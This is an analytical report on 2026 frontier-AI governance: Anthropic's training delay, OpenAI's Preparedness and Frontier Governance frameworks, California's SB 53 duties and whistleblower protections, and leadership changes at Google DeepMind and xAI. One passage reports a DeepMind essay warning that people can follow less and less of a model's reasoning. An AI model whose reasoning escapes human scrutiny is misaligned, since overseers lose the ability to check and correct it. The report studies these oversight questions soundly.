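Anthropic reached its new AI research threshold within nine months. It told US regulators so on November 10, 2026, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this on its overall pace and on "what we expect from future models", not on its existing models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one the direction of the company's research.

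On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to improve the model's alignment and make it harder to steal, and would extend the delay if progress was too slow. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. The company would test a 14-day wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, although Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days.

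Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is good evidence against the view that the company could no longer afford to slow down, although one day's trading cannot show why investors bought.

The delay is weaker evidence of what a successor would do, because Anthropic presented it as voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's measures first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Since April, the scaling policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate. A new chief executive would be equally free to end this delay early or never order another.

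### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had said it would review the framework at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025. The framework therefore predates the 2025 restructuring, and it does not mention that OpenAI now consists of a foundation and a company or that the Safety and Security Committee can stop a release.

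The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Sam Altman led OpenAI both then and when it published the first version in 2023.

A more serious gap is that the framework sets out no safeguards for the most dangerous models, those with "critical" capabilities, because OpenAI planned to add those safeguards before any model got that far. In the summer of 2026 it decided that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had critical capabilities in hacking. OpenAI paused some training and testing, so the framework did affect its actions, but it had to choose the safeguards when the model already existed. On August 18 it promised new safeguards and an updated framework, and ten days later it restarted its largest training run. Not For Private Gain had seen no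 new version by September, and none appears to have been published by early December.

Safety rules are easier to weaken when a company writes them late. If managers set a security standard when a valuable model is nearly ready, they know how much revenue each extra week of work would delay, something they could not know before the model existed.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Such a developer must:

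- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft, uses outside assessors and manages the dangers of models it uses internally
- follow that framework
- review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days
- publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases the model
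- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, which can reach $1 million for each violation. A company also breaks the law if it makes materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

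Suppose a new chief executive quietly cancels a test that the company's published framework requires. If the framework were voluntary, the board could ignore employees who complained. Under SB 53, the company would be breaking the law, even if everyone who wrote the framework had left, because the duty belongs to the company. A buyer that took over the business would have the same duties if it met the size thresholds. Only legislators can repeal the law, though companies can lobby them to do so.

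The chief executive could still get rid of the test by amending the framework. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for most of the safeguards and does not require anyone outside the company to approve a change. If Anthropic's 2023 pledge had been in a framework covered by the law, the company could still have withdrawn it, as long as it published the new text and its reasons. Anthropic published both anyway when it withdrew the pledge. It also promises to publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, a slightly stricter deadline than the law's.

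SB 53 is therefore more useful against successors who ignore a promise than against those who openly withdraw it. Publication still gives employees, customers and the attorney general a dated record of each promise a company weakens or withdraws. Such a record would have been useful to Musk in his case against OpenAI. The law can also help expose a company's gradual departure from its framework if the framework is specific, since a promise to test every model before internal use is easier to check than a promise to take testing seriously.

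### Protection for employees who report

An attorney general will seldom know that a company has skipped a test unless an employee reports it. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to investigate. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent such reports. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees.

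Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform officers and directors every quarter. Anthropic's scaling policy has similar protections, including anonymous reports, quarterly updates to the board and a ban on retaliation. A later board could remove these protections from the policy, but those in the statute would still apply.

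SB 53's protection also excludes most of a company's staff, and it does not cover reports to journalists or private evaluators. The exclusion of private evaluators could matter to the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, because the dispute is partly about how one of them communicated with METR, a private evaluator. SB 53 would not protect reports made only to METR, though other employment laws might. It is not publicly known whether the three had also reported concerns to anyone on the law's list of protected recipients.

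### Two frameworks at one company

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The Preparedness Framework remained in effect. If OpenAI breaks the new framework, it risks penalties under SB 53. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the older one and identifies these differences:

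| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches critical capability in biology or chemistry, hacking or AI research | OpenAI stops developing it further | No equivalent commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are adequate | An internal Safety Advisory Group | Does not give the group this responsibility |
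| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly limited to models released outside the company |

One would expect these differences under a law that lets companies write their own rules but punishes them for breaking those rules. Because each broken promise could bring a penalty, a company's lawyer will advise it to replace "will" with "may". SB 53, for example, requires OpenAI to describe how it uses outside assessors but does not require it to use any. The last difference may be harder to defend, because the statute specifically requires a framework to address the risks of internal use.

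OpenAI could reasonably answer that a legal document should contain only what the company can guarantee, and that it would publish fewer ambitious goals if each one exposed it to a penalty. That is a good argument for having two documents, as long as the company keeps following both. But a new leader under financial pressure would know that abandoning the document of ambitious goals carries less risk of a penalty.

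Anthropic also has separate documents: a scaling policy, which it calls "voluntary", and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which deals with SB 53. In one respect the law is broader than the policy. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples, and version 3.0 refers to existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage could therefore fall under the law, even though the scaling policy is mainly about larger disasters.

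The ban on misleading statements might also give the voluntary documents some legal force. If a company told the public that it followed its Preparedness Framework or scaling policy while secretly ignoring it, the attorney general could argue that the company had misled people about how it manages catastrophic risk. No court appears to have considered this argument, and a company could avoid such a claim by openly withdrawing the policy.

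### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months. Not For Private Gain reports that critics accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety laws when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, but no court appears to have ruled on the accusation. California sued OpenAI in November under other state laws.

The penalty may be too small to have much effect. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites reports in June that Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion in a single quarter. At that rate, it would take in $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation, in about 12 minutes. A company that broke its framework many times could owe far more, and customers might worry more about a finding that it had broken its own safety rules than about the fine. But a chief executive who compared only the maximum penalty for one violation with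 the revenue from an early release would release early.

Outsiders also have little information about how well companies comply, because the incident reports and risk summaries that companies send to the state are exempt from public records requests. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary of safety incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports.

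## Developers without an outside guardian: Google DeepMind and xAI

California's safety law covers Google and xAI as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither Google nor xAI has a mission guardian who could object if a new leader weakened its safety rules. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking legal protection from Google and did not get it. Elon Musk gave xAI a legal duty to consider the public, but the company dropped it about 14 months later.

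### What DeepMind's founders asked for

When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, Google promised them an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. The founders also wanted to keep that technology away from armies. *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel：AI发展需哲学视角与伦理框架* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes a ban on military use as one of the original conditions of the sale.

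Google did not disclose who sat on the ethics board. According to Futurism's summary of an investigation by 1843 magazine, Hassabis and his original team controlled the board, not Google. If so, DeepMind had a kind of guardian, but some of the board's members worked for the company they were supposed to restrain.

The founders later asked for more independence. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that DeepMind's leaders had proposed a partial spinout and the kind of legal structure nonprofit groups use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

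DeepMind's founders made their most important request too late, after Google had bought the company. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield got an independent board for Ben & Jerry's because they negotiated it before Unilever owned the company. By 2021 DeepMind's leaders had no shares to withhold from a sale or to vote, and they relied on Google for money and computers, though they could still threaten to resign.

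DeepMind still has a British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, with its own directors. The directors state in *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* that they intended to promote "the long-term success of the Company" and considered its stakeholders. British law requires this of all company directors, and Alphabet, which owns the company, can replace them. The aim on Google DeepMind's website, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", has no more legal force than Google's motto "Don't Be Evil" had.

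The lab lost more of its freedom after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Google merged its other main AI research group into DeepMind and made the combined lab responsible for its commercial models. 虎嗅网 reports that Hassabis described the competition as wartime and acknowledged that it had pushed AI development away from the more careful course he had planned.

### The weapons pledge

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

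Google removed that list in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced the change. They argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on aims including national security. The revised principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Google could keep these promises and still do some military work that the old list excluded.

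Google withdrew a clear commitment without needing approval from anyone outside the company, and it did so while DeepMind's founder was still chief executive. People can reasonably disagree about whether this made the world less safe, since a promise not to arm a democratic government is different from a promise not to release a dangerous model.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its AI. According to 虎嗅网, the agreement covers any lawful government purpose and goes against the condition of DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google. That accusation is hard to check because the sale terms do not appear to be public. Even if the condition was binding, it was probably a promise to the sellers, who could waive it. By 2026 Hassabis and Legg worked for Google, and Suleyman had left.

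Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees said publicly that they had resigned over the agreement. Their departures do not appear to have changed it. Employees' influence over military work seems to have weakened since 2018, when a protest made Google give up a contract, though many more people took part in that protest.

### The handover of August 2026

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over its daily leadership. He had worked at DeepMind for 13 years and started its deep learning team.

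*The next chapter of our AI momentum* pairs Hassabis's message to staff with one from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis wrote that he had chosen to give up his "day-to-day operational responsibilities", and Pichai wrote that the two of them had long been discussing such a role. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold supervoting shares with about half of Alphabet's votes, which gives them great influence over who sits on the board. Nobody in this chain has a duty to put safety ahead of profit.

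The two men gave somewhat different reasons. Hassabis believed AGI was "close at hand" and wanted time to influence what followed. He also planned to do more at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, which he still leads. Pichai praised that work but also told staff that "we have to accelerate all this work and stay focused on the AI frontier".

Google was under pressure to move faster. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late, and two prominent researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic in one week in June. Google did not attribute the change of leadership to the delays, and Axios cites no evidence that Pichai forced Hassabis out. Hassabis may have wanted the new job while Pichai wanted someone who would focus on shipping models.

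Hassabis's new role as chair is advisory. He will work with Pichai on strategy and advise Kavukcuoglu and the lab's other leaders on models and research. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned a power to stop a release, set the safety budget or choose the lab's next head. In a public post quoted in Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026), Pichai made Kavukcuoglu "responsible for all aspects of model development".

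Suppose Kavukcuoglu wanted to release a model that Hassabis considered dangerous. Hassabis could argue with him and then appeal to Pichai. If Pichai approved the release, Hassabis could only accept it, resign or object in public. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, is far less famous, but his committee has a formal right to halt a release.

A public objection from Hassabis would still hurt Google. He has a Nobel Prize and founded the lab, and many of its researchers joined because of him. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Alphabet's shares fell around 5 percent on the news of his move, although investors learned the same day that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving.

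The Information argued that the announcement "doesn't mean much", because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab day to day. Since June 2025 he had also reported directly to Pichai in a second job as Google's chief AI architect, a role Semafor described when Google created it. This is good evidence that the lab's work would continue much as before. But it also suggests that much of Hassabis's control had passed to someone who answered to Pichai more than a year before Hassabis gave up his title, which is less reassuring about DeepMind's independence.

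Axios found that some staff saw Kavukcuoglu's title as a further loss of influence for the lab, because he is a senior vice president and Hassabis had been a chief executive. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers feared the barrier between DeepMind and its parent was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy and that London, where it began, remained central.

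### The first four months

Four months is too short to judge the handover. Kavukcuoglu inherited models that were already in development, along with the lab's staff and safety rules, so most of what Google has released since August reflects earlier decisions. The public record so far is thin:

- **Safety policy.** Pichai and Hassabis announced no change to the lab's safety framework in August, and Google does not appear to have announced one since as a result of the handover.
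- **Safety staffing.** Google does not appear to have published figures that would let outsiders compare the number of safety researchers before and after August. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, two prominent safety researchers, were still there in September, as was Legg.
- **Public statements.** The lab's founders have continued to call for caution, while Kavukcuoglu's interviews have concentrated on products and strategy.

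In July, before the handover, Hassabis called for an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown across the industry (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). In September Google opened the DeepMind Institute, led by Hassabis, Legg and Manyika, to study how AGI might affect society. According to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), Legg told the Financial Times that the industry must not let AI's capabilities get ahead of safety, and that a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow frontier model releases was worth considering.

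One of the institute's first essays, by Shah and Dragan, criticized OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They saw a worrying decline in how much of the model's reasoning people could follow, and warned that competition could weaken companies' incentives to fix this. The essay shows that DeepMind's safety researchers can still speak publicly about such problems, but criticizing a competitor does Google little harm. A similar essay about a Gemini model would be stronger evidence that they can speak freely.

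Kavukcuoglu has spoken mainly about subjects other than the dangers of AI. Montti (2026), in *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*, covers an interview about turning Gemini into a tool that completes tasks for its users. The Information advertised its interview, *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*, as a discussion of Google's AI strategy and when autonomous systems will arrive. Interviewers choose many of the topics, so this is weak evidence about his priorities. It does suggest a division of labor in which the people who speak most about danger are no longer in charge of the models.

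A better test will come when Kavukcuoglu has to choose between keeping a safeguard and meeting an important release date. Outsiders may not learn of that choice, because no guardian or state agreement requires Google to report it.

### How xAI dropped its public purpose

Musk founded xAI on March 9, 2023, according to the encyclopedia entry *xAI (company)*. He incorporated it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation. The Decoder reported that its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". This wording comes almost directly from Nevada's statute and is not specific to AI.

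Nevada makes benefit corporation status harder to give up than Delaware does. Under Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2025), two-thirds of the votes in every class and series of stock must approve the change, including shares that normally carry no vote. Delaware's default is a simple majority. In Nevada, a guardian that held a single share of its own class, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does, would automatically have a veto over the change.

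xAI had no such guardian, and it ended its benefit status in May 2024. It filed the change with Nevada's secretary of state but did not announce it, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays an investigation by CNBC. Musk had a lawsuit against OpenAI at the time. A year later his lawyer in that dispute, Marc Toberoff, was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation, and CNBC thought he seemed unaware of the change.

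The vote count does not appear to be public. Semafor describes xAI's shareholder base as controlled by Musk and populated by his friends, so the two-thirds rule was probably no obstacle. A high threshold protects a mission only if some voters might disagree with the founder.

Nevada's other requirements also did little. A benefit corporation must send shareholders a report within 120 days of the end of its financial year and post it online. The company must measure itself against an independent standard but does not need an outside audit. According to MediaPost, xAI never delivered a report. If its financial year ended in December, its first report was due at the end of April 2024, shortly before xAI gave up its benefit corporation status.

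Only the company, a director, a large enough shareholder or someone named in the company's articles or bylaws could have sued over the missing report. Musk could have used the articles or bylaws to name an outside enforcer, such as a university or a safety organization, but there is no sign that he did.

A month after the change, xAI began running dozens of gas turbines to power its data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, accused it of violating the Clean Air Act. Benefit status would not have barred the turbines, because Nevada only requires directors to consider the community and the environment, and they could have considered both and gone ahead. The Clean Air Act applied to xAI with or without that status.

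On February 2, 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX, a rocket company he also controls, had acquired xAI (Dawn's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026)). xAI had bought Musk's social network X in March 2025, and his car company Tesla had recently invested $2 billion in xAI, according to Fortune (2026). Because xAI was no longer a benefit corporation, it did not need the two-thirds vote in every class that a benefit corporation needs for a merger that ends its status.

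### Relying on people or on structure

Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab, which they founded after leaving OpenAI, also rely on their leaders rather than on a guardian. DeepMind offers some support for this approach. Hassabis chose to stay for 12 years after the sale and kept safety researchers near the center of the lab, though Google never gave him a legal right to put safety first. His successor has worked with him since DeepMind's early years and, in Hassabis's words, "has been championing GDM's mission from day one". A guardian made up of part-time outsiders might understand the lab's models less well than either leader. Google can also pay for a delay from its advertising and cloud computing profits, so no investor can threaten to let the lab fail.

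But the same people agreed to most of the retreats. Hassabis helped announce the end of the weapons pledge, and Musk controlled xAI throughout. Both companies weakened a commitment without a change of leader, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Founders who trust their own judgment may readily believe that circumstances have changed, and their colleagues may struggle to contradict them.

Culture also depends on who stays. After 27 years at Google, Dean left to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate scientific research. He told the New York Times that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest, Nolan reports. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply Discovery Loop's computing power, so Dean will not be entirely free of its influence, but he still thought the legal form made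 a difference.

xAI is a warning against expecting much from the form alone. Its charter named a public purpose and Nevada set a high threshold for removing it, but everyone who could have defended that purpose either answered to Musk or had invested with him. DeepMind had the opposite problem, with a respected defender who had no formal power. A legal structure would not have freed the lab from its dependence on Google's computers, but it could have forced Google to ask for consent, or at least to give notice, before changing the terms.

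Hassabis turned 50 in 2026 and may remain chair for many years. His successor will have the same title but probably not a Nobel Prize or the loyalty of the researchers Hassabis hired. Alphabet could prepare now by giving the chair a written right to see safety tests before a release, and by requiring Pichai to tell Alphabet's independent directors whenever he approves a model that the chair opposed.
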